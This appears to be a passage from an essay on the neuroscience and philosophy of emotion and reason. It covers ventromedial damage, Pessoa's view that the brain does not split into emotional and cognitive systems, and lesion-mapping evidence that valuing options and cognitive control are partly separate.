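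K.C.'s case doesn't show that patience is possible without emotion, since he could still want money. Patients with ventromedial damage would be a better test, but the evidence conflicts. In one study they discounted later rewards more steeply than other people did, while in Fellows and Farah's study they discounted normally. The patients in the second study did think less far ahead, in that the future events they came up with were closer in time. Caring about the future and thinking far into it may depend on different abilities.

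### Whether the brain divides into emotional and cognitive parts

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa thinks it is a mistake to look for separate systems of emotion and reason in the brain. In a 2008 paper and in *The Cognitive-Emotional Brain* (2013), he argues that brain regions known for one are also heavily involved in the other. The amygdala, for example, responds to threats, but it also helps direct attention and assess value. Regions also work in networks whose makeup changes with the task. Someone deciding whether to confront a rude neighbour is remembering, predicting, getting angry and holding back, and Pessoa doubts that any network involved is purely emotional or purely cognitive.

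If Pessoa is right, the brain's mechanisms do not divide into emotional and rational ones, so redrawing MacLean's boundary would not fix the problem. This would also explain why ventromedial damage has such mixed effects. Schneider and Koenigs report that the damage affects emotion and choice, and can also lead patients to produce false memories without meaning to deceive.

However, two functions can share brain tissue and still be different. K.C. lost both his memory of past events and his ability to imagine future ones, but remembering a holiday is still different from planning one. Pessoa's evidence therefore doesn't show that reason and emotion are inseparable in concept. Whether they are depends on philosophical arguments such as Nussbaum's, which brain scans can't settle.

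The mechanisms may also be partly separate. In *Lesion mapping of cognitive control and value-based decision making in the prefrontal cortex*, Gläscher, Adolphs and colleagues (2012) compared the test results of 344 people with the locations of their brain damage. Poor performance on the Iowa gambling task was most strongly associated with ventromedial damage. Difficulty with tasks such as switching between rules was associated with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is higher up and further to the side, and to the anterior cingulate cortex. So damage can affect how people value their options more than how they control their attention, or the reverse.

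This separation is real, but it isn't between emotion and reason, because valuing options is part of both emotion and planning. People with dorsolateral damage can also do badly at the gambling task. There seems to be a similar overlap in rats, whose orbitofrontal cortex is involved both in something like regret and in learning from the results of choices.
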